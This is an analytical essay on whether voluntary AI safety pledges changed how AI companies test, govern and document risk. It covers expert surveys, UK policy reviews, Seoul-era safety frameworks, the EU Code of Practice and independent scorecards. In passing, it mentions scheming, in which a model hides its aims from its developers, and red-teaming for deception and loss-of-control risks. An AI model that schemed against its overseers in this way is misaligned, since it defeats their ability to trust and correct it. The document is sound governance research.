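Companies leave things out of the documents they publish, as Anthropic did with its biosecurity testing until after it had signed a safety pledge. Since spring 2023, researchers, officials and journalists have also questioned AI safety experts and the companies directly. The answers cover firms missing from the early documents, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection, but they depend on how the question was worded and what the person answering stood to gain.

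### What experts wanted in spring 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI ran the survey reported in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) from 26 April to 8 May of that year, as the White House was opening its talks with company heads. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The researchers invited 92 experts, and 51 replied (55.4%). About half of the respondents worked at "AGI labs", a label that covered OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Of the 33 who agreed to be named, 11 gave Google DeepMind as their affiliation and one gave Anthropic.

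Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85.2% agreed with each statement. Seven statements reached 98% agreement, including those that labs should assess risks before deployment, run dangerous capability evaluations, commission third-party audits of their models and bring in external red teams.

These figures measure what experts thought labs should do. Schuett and colleagues did not ask anyone what their employer did, and they ran the survey before any company had signed a pledge. The list of statements also came partly from the labs. Some described things that individual labs already did, such as dangerous capability evaluations, or had announced, such as third-party audits, so some lab staff who agreed with them were endorsing their own company's practices or plans. Lab staff agreed with the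 statements more than academics did, with a mean of 1.54 against 1.16.

Lab staff agreed less strongly with two statements that would place a heavier burden on a company. Their mean score was 0.5 for telling a government before deploying a powerful model, compared with 1.5 among academics, and 1.4 for pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, compared with 1.9 among everyone else. The sample was small, and neither difference was statistically significant. Still, these two statements are the closest to what governments later sought at Bletchley and Seoul, and one would expect promises on them to be the hardest to keep.

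Agreement might also have been lower if the statements had been more precise. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording raised it, and they did not specify whether labs should act immediately or only as AGI came closer.

In the paper's discussion, Schuett and colleagues give some evidence from public documents of what labs did. They found that red-teaming was already common at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which adds Google to the companies with a documented practice before July 2023. All three were working on dangerous capability evaluations, although the DeepMind source gave only the views of its alignment team. The researchers found no public sign of risk assessments before training or of emergency response plans. No lab appeared to have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

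The White House pledge covered red-teaming, which these labs already did, but not the governance posts they lacked. The Seoul text came closer to addressing the gaps in their practice, with promises on internal roles and on assessing risk before and during training. If a pledge changed conduct at the leading labs, the change is more likely to be found in these areas than in red-teaming.

Schuett and colleagues also held a workshop with 21 people on 5 May. One obstacle discussed was that a lab might accept lower profits for the sake of safety only if its rivals did the same. A pledge that all the labs sign together could ease that problem, which is a reason to expect some effect but not evidence of one. Participants also proposed a detailed analysis of the labs' existing practices. If someone had done this analysis that month, it would have been a much better baseline for judging the White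 House pledge than anything now available.

### The safety policies of October 2023

In September 2023 the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. The government published the answers on 27 October, the week before the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine areas covered by the request. The White House pledge had already covered six of them: red-teaming, reporting and information sharing, security of model weights, reports of vulnerabilities, marking of AI-generated material, and research on risks. The other three were monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling".

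A scaling policy is much the same as the safety framework that companies later promised in the Seoul pledge. The company also names in the policy whom it will notify if it finds a risk.

On the same day, the UK government published its own list of 42 good practices in the nine areas. The accompanying press notice, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, described the list as a mixture of processes that some frontier developers were already carrying out and others that academics and civil society were considering. It added that several companies were already implementing capability scaling, and that the list was a voluntary point of reference. Like the Seoul preamble, the list partly described the industry's existing practice.

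Fifteen researchers, working with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, then compared the companies' answers with the list. They included specialists in AI alignment, forecasting, regulation and the security of language models. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, describes the method. For each of the 42 practices, a company earned two points if its answer met the standard, one if it might have, and none if it failed, for a maximum of 84 points. At least two people assigned and checked each score. Inflection also submitted a policy, but the researchers scored only the other six companies.

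| Company | Score | Strong points | Where it lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | The only company with a published scaling policy | Controls on training data, a question it took to be about user data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | A dedicated team vets requests to use data for research | Scaling policy still in preparation |
| Microsoft | 75% | Security controls | No scaling policy of its own; referred to OpenAI's unfinished one |
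| OpenAI | 74% | Safety research | Scaling policy unfinished; security slightly behind other companies |
| Amazon | 58% | Physical security of data centres | Short answers; no model cards and no commitment to third-party audits |
| Meta | 48% | Research on AI risks | Security of model weights; preventing and monitoring misuse |

A company whose answers "maybe" met all 42 practices would score 50% without clearly meeting any of them, so Anthropic's 82% is not the share of practices it followed. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's scores differ by one point out of 84. Meta scored low partly because it releases model weights openly, which leaves it unable to monitor or cut off the people who use them.

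Every company met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety. The researchers thought this might mean the government had worded the practice too vaguely. No company met either the practice of inviting outsiders to assess its training data or the practice of preparing to withdraw a model rapidly in a worst-case misuse scenario.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants an indefinite halt to progress toward AGI, assessed the same answers in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*. MIRI's Nate Soares and Matthew Gray each ranked the six companies, and Soares would have given all six a failing grade. Like the Leverhulme scorers, both put Anthropic at or near the top and Meta at the bottom. But they placed OpenAI well above Google DeepMind and Microsoft, while the Leverhulme scores for the three were almost level.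 The Leverhulme researchers checked answers against the government's list, whereas Soares and Gray judged how good the policies were and drew on what they already knew of the companies.

Gray often found little to compare. One company offered a maximum bug bounty of $15,000 and another $20,000, and he doubted that the difference mattered. Soares objected more broadly that what matters is a company's conduct rather than its written answers to a government. The Leverhulme scores offer a little support for this, since Anthropic lost points for misunderstanding a question and Amazon for writing briefly, and neither shortcoming shows what the company did with its data or models.

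The October 2023 answers came too late to serve as a baseline for the White House pledge, which seven companies had signed three months earlier. A practice described in the answers could have started before the pledge or because of it. The British government had asked companies to outline their policies, but not when each practice had started or why. The Leverhulme scorers worked from those answers, so they could not supply the dates either.

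The October answers are the nearest thing to a baseline for the Seoul pledge, which came almost seven months later. They show that one of the six companies had published a scaling policy and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were each working on one. Those two would probably have published something without Seoul, so the pledge had more potential to prompt a new framework at Amazon, Meta and perhaps Microsoft.

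This baseline leaves out nine of the sixteen original Seoul signers, which did not publish answers and include most of the firms for which a safety framework might have been new. The British government had also been pressing companies about capability scaling since September. If a company began drafting a policy because the government had asked for one, its plans still belong in the baseline for Seoul. Comparing 2025 with October 2023 would then fairly estimate the Seoul pledge's effect but underestimate the effect of government requests as a whole.

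### Journalists' and researchers' questions after the first year

In July 2024, on the first anniversary of the White House pledge, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signers what they had done since. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024), a summary of the resulting article, reports more red-teaming and watermarking, with large caveats. *MIT Technology Review* concluded that it was unclear what the commitments had changed and whether the companies would have taken these measures anyway. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published for the same anniversary, called adherence "patchy", which describes compliance but not whether the pledge caused it.

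Amy Miller of MLex repeated the exercise that November for *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller 2024). Six of the seven companies sent details, and Inflection sent a short statement. All of them reported testing their latest systems internally and externally before release. Anthropic and OpenAI added that they tested with the British and American government institutes before launching their newest models. None of the companies' updates contained the word "audit", although almost every expert in the 2023 survey had wanted third-party audits.

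Miller also quoted Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, who thought the commitments were working. As an example, he said that companies now publish a model card with each major new system. But OpenAI had already published one for GPT-4 before it signed the commitments.

The answers Miller received are more useful on watermarking, because at least one includes a date. Microsoft told her that since late 2023 it had automatically attached data on origin to images made with DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. That was a few months after Microsoft signed the pledge, so the pledge may have started the practice. But DALL-E 3 came out that autumn, so Microsoft may simply have built the feature into a new product.

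The fullest answers are in emails to the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, which wrote to signers in December 2024. It asked each company what specific actions it had taken "to align with" the commitments. That wording encourages companies to list all their relevant practices, regardless of when they began, and the companies that replied did so.

Google introduced its list as a continuation of work it had started in 2014. It went through the eight commitments one by one and named several additions since its last update in autumn 2023, including a red team for content-related risks and an extension of SynthID, its watermarking tool, to text and video. It also mentioned a $10 million fund for independent safety research, set up with other members of the Frontier Model Forum and philanthropic partners. Google cited its signing of the Seoul commitments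 as evidence that it was keeping its information-sharing commitment.

Amazon wrote that it had continued to invest in safety "in line with" the commitments since joining them. It reported testing its Nova models in-house and working with other companies on red-teaming methods for weapons risks and for deception by models. It also reported belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, which launched in 2023 without Amazon. Joining the Forum was a step toward what the pledge asked for, but Amazon did not say it joined because of the pledge.

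Palantir's reply is the clearest example of a company citing earlier practice to show that it had met a commitment. Palantir, which sells data software, explained that most of the commitments were aimed at developers of foundation models, which it is not. For the commitment on rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities, it cited a bug bounty it had started in 2019 and expanded in 2020, more than three years before it signed.

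Eighteen months after signing, Inflection admitted that it was still "exploring ways" to involve independent experts in evaluating its models, had no formal watermarking system and planned to publish regular reports on its models' capabilities. Seven weeks earlier its chief executive, Sean White, had told Miller that the company was continuing to work on internal and external red-teaming. Both statements can be true if "working on" includes making plans, but a reader of White's statement would have assumed that outsiders were already testing the models. Either theory of treaty compliance could explain the gaps, since Inflection may have lacked the incentive or the means.

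Microsoft answered the Brennan Center only on a separate accord about deceptive AI content in elections.

None of these four companies told the Brennan Center that it had started a practice because of the White House pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge had no effect. Companies that sign a pledge want credit for keeping it, but they also want to appear to have been responsible before anyone asked, so they have reason not to say that they began testing only under government pressure. The people who answer such emails usually work in communications or policy and may not know why an engineering team started a particular test. Asking when each practice began, what its budget was beforehand, and whether safety staff had cited the pledge in an internal argument would give better evidence. Wang and colleagues, who scored compliance from public documents, also lacked information about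 causes.

### Reports to the G7 since 2025

The G7 group of rich democracies launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023 and later agreed a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that does policy research for its mostly wealthy members, opened a reporting scheme for the code. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheme's questionnaire, which has 39 open-ended questions in seven sections, from risk evaluation to the marking of AI-generated content. Organisations had submitted 24 reports by late November 2025, and 25 by 4 May 2026 according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page kept by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a civil society group.

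The reporting organisations include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but most of the others do not build frontier models. Nine of the first 24 organisations were Japanese and seven were American, and they included telecoms operators and firms with fewer than ten employees. Bogen and colleagues found that the reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Some organisations wrote as developers and others as users of somebody else's model, and several marked multiple questions as not applicable. These differences make it difficult to compare companies.

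OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* draws ten findings from the first 20 reports. Many organisations described red-teaming, and those developing highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. By then the Seoul pledge also required such thresholds, and some developers had been preparing them since 2023, so the Hiroshima code cannot be credited with the thresholds in these reports. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI answers the first question, on how it classifies risks, by describing its own Preparedness Framework.

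The G7 exercise produced one reported change, which was in coordination. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This resembles the argument from routine that Chayes and Chayes made about treaties. But the OECD does not report that anyone tested a model differently as a result, and it does not name the participants or say how many there were. Organisations that found the exercise useless had less reason to take part, and those that never submitted a report could not describe the benefits of preparing one.

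Some participants told the OECD that they reported as a diplomatic signal that they accepted international norms, while others did so to prepare for regulation or to reassure clients. Participants objected strongly to any ranking of the reports, saying it would penalise honesty. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, does grade companies, partly on their answers to its own survey.

European law is another possible explanation for changes that appear in the reports. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that the OECD's analysis of the reports showed an emphasis on EU legislation as a guide to how organisations govern AI. A company preparing for binding rules would have had to document its risk management anyway. For practices that began in 2024 or later, the baseline has to include that preparation, and only what companies did beyond it can be attributed to a pledge.

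## Safety frameworks before and after the Seoul pledge

The Seoul pledge asked companies to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Outsiders can check this more easily than testing habits, because frameworks are dated and public, so anyone can see which companies had one before the pledge, which wrote one afterwards and which never did. It is harder to establish why a company did or did not write one, because lawmakers in Brussels and California were working toward a similar requirement around the same time.

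A safety framework sets out which capabilities trigger tests, safeguards or a halt. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR introduced the concept in 2023, and a company first tried it that September.

### Twelve frameworks in eighteen months

| Company | First framework | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | October 2024, March and May 2025, February 2026, and four minor revisions since |
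| OpenAI | December 2023, as a beta | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February and September 2025 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | |
| xAI | Draft by March 2025 | August 2025 |
| Nvidia | February or March 2025 | |
| Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver | By March 2025 | |

Most of the exact dates come from Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, which reproduces METR's dated list from March 2026. METR's *Published company policies* adds Anthropic's recent revisions, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives the later versions from Meta and xAI.

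Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety frameworks before the Seoul summit of May 2024. METR's list dates Google DeepMind's first framework only to that month, which leaves unclear whether it came before the summit. The company had told the British government in October 2023 that it was preparing a scaling policy, so it did not get the idea from Seoul. The summit may have influenced when it published.

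Most of the other frameworks appeared within a few months. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had frameworks by November 2025, and the number had more than doubled during the year. If the total was 12, at most five companies had a framework at the start of the year. METR (2025) had already counted 12 in March, so at least seven companies would have published theirs in the first three months of 2025, around a deadline of 10 February.

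### What the Seoul text took over

METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in August 2024. None of the three had issued a new version since the summit, so the comparison covers the versions that existed when governments announced the pledge. The table lists METR's findings beside the Seoul clauses, as AGORA reproduces them.

| Subject | Seoul text | The three earlier frameworks |
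|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain the choice, and give specific examples | All three set capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks |
| Testing | Assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training; monitor how close a model is to a threshold | Evaluations that try to draw out a model's full abilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment |
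| Mitigations | Explain how the company will choose and apply safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights | Security against increasingly sophisticated thieves, and safeguards against misuse |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold | Conditions for halting both development and deployment if mitigations are insufficient |
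| Accountability | Assign roles and resources, and explain what part outsiders play | An intention to explore oversight by third parties or boards |
| Governments | Take input on thresholds from trusted actors, including home governments as appropriate | Nothing comparable in METR's summary |

The Seoul text has the same basic structure as the earlier frameworks. All three had a counterpart even to its most demanding clause, the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks the company cannot contain. By signing, these companies repeated to governments a commitment they had already made publicly.

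The resemblance does not show that officials copied company documents. The British government had included capability scaling in its own list of good practices in October 2023, when only Anthropic had published a policy, and METR was promoting the idea widely, so company staff and officials may have drawn on the same source. Current versions of the company documents don't settle the question. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures", which is close to the Seoul wording, but the company had signed the pledge sixteen months earlier.

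The Seoul text asked for more precision than the three companies had offered. Its closing notes also say that it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached a threshold. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) collected the criticisms that researchers had made of the three frameworks by January 2025, several of them about unclear thresholds. OpenAI's framework referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which careful readers could interpret differently. Anthropic had not finished defining its highest thresholds. OpenAI had also written its framework when GPT-4 was the newest public model, and it did not cover scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers.

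Eight months after signing, the leading companies still fell short on the pledge's new commitments, though they already had the practices that predated it. Downs and colleagues would expect this from signers that face no penalty, but eight months is a short time, and all three companies revised their frameworks during the following year.

### Which signers published

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signers had published a framework. Six others had published nothing that METR counted in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its running list of the documents: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. Of the remaining two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

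Three signers already had frameworks before the pledge, and nine of the other seventeen produced one afterward. Five of the seven that had also signed the White House pledge did so, compared with four of the ten that had not. None of the three Chinese signers published a framework. Some of the companies that published nothing could argue that the pledge did not apply to them, since it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for example, was hardly building such models by 2025.

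The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, graded the original sixteen signers nine days after the deadline. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every component of the pledge. Those ten included Meta, which had published a framework two weeks earlier, and xAI, which had a draft by then or soon after, so the assessment covered more than whether a document existed. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

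METR checked the twelve frameworks for nine elements. The three earlier frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, contain all nine, as do three of the nine later ones, from Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The other six lack at least one, and the missing elements often involve the Seoul clauses on thresholds and stopping. The next table shows those elements for the nine later frameworks, with a score from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025).

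| Company | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 24% |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | 21% |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | 18% |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | 18% |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | 16% |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | 16% |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | 11% |
| Naver | No | Yes | No | 10% |
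| Cohere | No | No | No | 8% |

A "yes" in METR's comparison means only that the element is present in some form. Amazon's promise that its developers "will apply appropriate safeguards" once a model crosses a threshold counts, and so does xAI's description of thresholds that it "may utilize".

Stelling and Murray, then at the non-profit SaferAI, tried to capture such differences. They scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A firm commitment scored higher than a phrase like "we may consider". They published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

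Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Google DeepMind 20%, an average of 29%. The nine later publishers averaged 16%, though two of them, G42 and Meta, scored above Google DeepMind, whose framework relied more on discretionary wording. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place deserves some scepticism, although the reasoning behind it is open to inspection.

These percentages look worse than they are, because the researchers chose a benchmark that no AI company had met. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 54%. The comparison between companies is more informative than the scores themselves, and so are the criteria on which nearly every company did badly. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none had a real process for discovering kinds of danger it had not already listed.

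The record on governance is more mixed. In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues found no sign of a chief risk officer or an internal audit team at any leading lab. By 2025, Anthropic described in detail a role close to a risk officer, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a related one. But seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. The Seoul pledge includes assigning roles and resources, so it may have had a small effect here, though Anthropic's role could have come from ordinary growth.

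The scores are also limited because Stelling and colleagues assessed only the frameworks and could not see what the companies did. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share evaluation results. A company may also do more than it writes down.

### Whether the pledge caused the later frameworks

The timing suggests that the pledge prompted companies to publish their frameworks. Meta published a week before the Paris deadline and Microsoft two days before it, and Google DeepMind issued its second version the same month. Nvidia signed on 7 February, as MLex reported. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among signers without a framework, but METR's March count includes an Nvidia framework. No law set a deadline in February 2025, so companies acting for other reasons would have had little cause to publish in the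 same few weeks.

The list of companies that published frameworks supports the same conclusion. All twelve had signed the Seoul pledge, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, two strong developers that had not signed, had published none. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because both companies are Chinese and the Chinese companies that did sign published no frameworks either. Companies also choose whether to sign, and Nvidia and Magic, which joined three days before the deadline, may have signed because they had a document ready or nearly ready.

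European law is the most serious rival explanation. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Independent experts wrote a Code of Practice to help companies comply, and Pistillo noted in January 2025 that the code's second draft already included a commitment to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" and make it available to the EU's AI Office. A company with European customers therefore had a reason to start writing a framework before the Paris summit, whether or not it had signed the Seoul pledge.

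The EU did not ask companies to publish the framework, though. CSET (2025) reports that the final Code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances. A company that only wanted to satisfy the EU could have sent its framework to the AI Office and kept it private.

Meta published a framework in February 2025 and then announced that it would not sign the Code. Mistral is listed as a signatory in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* but had no published framework in December 2025. Meta still has to obey the AI Act, so European law may have influenced it, but the Code alone does not explain which companies published frameworks.

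G42 is based in the United Arab Emirates and Naver in South Korea, and neither is on the Commission's list of signatories, so European law probably mattered less to them than to Microsoft or Amazon. South Korea's government co-hosted the Seoul summit, which gave Naver a diplomatic reason to publish a framework. The two companies' frameworks are the best candidates for an effect of the pledge that no law would have produced by the end of 2025, though Naver's is one of the weakest and G42 had outside help with its own.

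California's law on frontier models, SB 53, came too late to explain the first wave of published frameworks. It requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies. Its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and it was still a bill the previous September. The governor vetoed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, after the 2024 session, according to an analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). SB 1047 might have led some companies to start drafting frameworks in 2024, but it had already failed by the Paris deadline.

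The law matters more for later changes. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older policy. TensorFeed (2026), an unsigned website, reports that OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026, but no stronger source confirms this. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also connects the fuller frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching deadlines in the United States and Europe. Crediting the Seoul pledge with improvements after the middle of 2025 therefore requires separating them from legal compliance.

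Customers' concerns may explain what some frameworks contain better than whether they exist. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code in its framework. It left out autonomous replication, saying that research on the danger was immature. One would expect these priorities from a company answering its clients' questions. Cohere seems to have met the pledge's deadline with a document suited to its market. METR found neither thresholds nor conditions for stopping in it.

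Some companies also seem to have imitated others. Microsoft had referred the British government to OpenAI's unfinished policy in October 2023, and its 2025 framework sorts models into low, medium, high and critical risk, terms that OpenAI also used. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" resembles Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". METR wrote example frameworks and offered to help companies that wanted one. This help and the existing frameworks made it easier to comply, and both would have been available without the pledge. But they had been available for some time before February 2025, so imitation cannot easily explain why so many companies published then.

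This evidence makes it likely that the pledge led several companies to publish a framework sooner than they otherwise would have. For Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, the difference may be modest. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so these companies would probably have needed a similar document within about six months, though they might not have made it public. Companies with less exposure to the law might have had no framework without the pledge.

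### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers made AI Safety Commitments under the auspices of CAICT, a state research academy. Pistillo quotes their promises to build risk management mechanisms, set "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout a system's life. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the text strikingly similar to the Seoul commitments on red-teaming, transparency about what models can do, and organisational structures for security. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign at the Seoul summit itself, so the 2024 commitments extended similar promises to many more Chinese companies.

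The seventeen companies have not published frameworks of the kind METR lists. DeepSeek, one of the seventeen, had none in December 2025. Similarly worded pledges evidently do not lead to the same documents everywhere, which suggests that in the West the public deadline, foreign scrutiny and the example of rivals mattered more than the exact promises.

Chinese companies also face binding requirements on content labelling and incident reporting, together with voluntary national standards. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025), these give them stronger accountability on some measures than their Western counterparts. A developer that already reports to a regulator may see little use in publishing a safety policy. Zhipu's missing framework therefore shows that it broke its Seoul promise to publish one, but not that it does less to manage risk than a company with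 a weak framework.

### How much of the European Code was already practice

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of whether rule-writers were codifying what companies already did, though it covers the European Code rather than a pledge. It uses the Code's third draft, issued in March 2025. The draft's safety section applies only to the most powerful models, those that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk (*Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

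The researchers wanted to show regulators and developers which measures had a precedent, so they went through the sixteen commitments in that section measure by measure. For each measure, they searched public documents from more than a dozen companies, mainly frameworks and model cards, and copied out the relevant passages. For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies. They state that the report does not indicate whether any company complies with the law, and that they take no position on the Code or the companies' policies.

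One of the study's co-authors later made a similar point in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*. The Code requires two documents, a safety framework and a report on each model, which he described as basically the policies and system cards that companies already produce.

In July 2025, CSET wrote that the safety chapter of the final Code set a minimum standard that "goes far beyond current industry practices". Under the Code, a developer must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must describe how each could cause real-world harm, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the result with measurable limits it set beforehand. It should release the model only if every risk is acceptable. CSET contrasted this with assessments that found that companies had almost never defined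 an acceptable level of risk and that fewer than half of the firms reviewed had reported substantive tests for large-scale dangers.

Both findings can be right, partly because they concern different texts, the March draft and the July final version. Another reason is that the mapping study covers whether several companies do something like each measure, while CSET looks at whether a typical company does all of them. Suppose a code has twelve measures, and for each one, exactly five of twelve companies have a precedent. Every measure then has support in existing practice, but the average company carries out only five of the twelve, and possibly none carries out all of them.

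The SaferAI scores show the same gap in real documents, and the two studies share a lead author. A framework that combined every company's best provisions would score 54%, while the median company scores 18%. Some of the criteria resemble provisions of the Code, so the gap gives a rough idea of what a company would have to add.

Precedents can also be much weaker than the measure they match. Nine of the twelve frameworks contain thresholds, for example, but to satisfy the final Code, thresholds must be measurable and include at least one level that the model has not yet reached. A passage that names "severe" risk without defining it would count as relevant in a mapping exercise but would not satisfy the Code, and the mapping study does not claim that it would.

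The Code is designed to require more than current practice in at least some respects. Under the text reproduced in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), companies accept that suitable measures will often require "at least the state of the art". The Code defines that term as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice", as quoted by METR (2025) in notes to an example framework. A measure that companies already follow can thus become more demanding if the state of the art advances. Nobody has settled how much more demanding, since The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code establishes what makes a practice state of the art or who decides.

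The mapping study draws on company documents available in 2025, including frameworks that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others published at the Seoul deadline. Some of what it records as existing industry practice may therefore be a result of the pledge. Finding out how much of the Seoul text was already practice would require repeating the study with documents from before the summit, when at most three frameworks were available.

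## Repeated independent scorecards

SaferAI's percentages for the twelve safety frameworks describe those documents at one point in time. A *scorecard*, an independent body's graded comparison of companies' safety practices, can also show change if it is published regularly. If grades rose after companies signed a pledge, and rose more among signers than among other companies, that would be some evidence that the pledge had an added effect. Two such series cover most of the leading developers. The AI Safety Index grades safety practices broadly, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose. Both began after the first White House signing in July 2023.

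### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists four editions, dated November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. Over those editions, the number of companies graded grew from six to seven, eight and then nine, while the panel of outside experts who assign the grades had seven, six, eight and seven members.

For the latest edition, staff at the Future of Life Institute chose companies from a public leaderboard of AI models and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. They kept DeepSeek for one more edition although it had no model in the top ten at the time. They then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains.

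| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what staff look for | Best grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Dangerous capability evaluations, outside testing, bug bounties | C+ (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, watermarking, incidents, military use | B- (Anthropic) |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk | B- (Anthropic) |
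| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people | D+ (Anthropic, OpenAI) |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers | B (Anthropic) |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published model instructions, voluntary commitments, incident reports | B+ (Anthropic) |

Most of the evidence is public, such as system cards, policies, research papers and news reports. Staff also sent each company a survey of 35 questions, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it. (Z.ai is the Chinese developer that signed the Seoul pledge as Zhipu.ai.)

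Reviewers receive the evidence in grading sheets and give each company a letter grade for each domain in their field. The sheets define each grade. In governance, for example, a C means "basic accountability mechanisms" that are unclear or inconsistently applied. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains.

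The domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, so the indicators carry different weights. If reviewers weighed the indicators within a domain evenly, each of the four framework indicators would make up 1/24 of a company's overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators would make up 1/60.

The Institute acknowledges that it cannot check companies' claims or easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice. Its index has no indicator for the security of model weights, so it cannot show whether companies kept their White House commitment to protect them.

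Reviewers' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed. They can still estimate how much one reviewer affects a company's overall score. If seven reviewers grade a domain and one of them lowers the company's grade by a full letter, the overall score falls by 1/7 × 1/6, or about 0.02. If only three reviewers grade that domain, it falls by about 0.06.

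### Grades from 2024 to 2026

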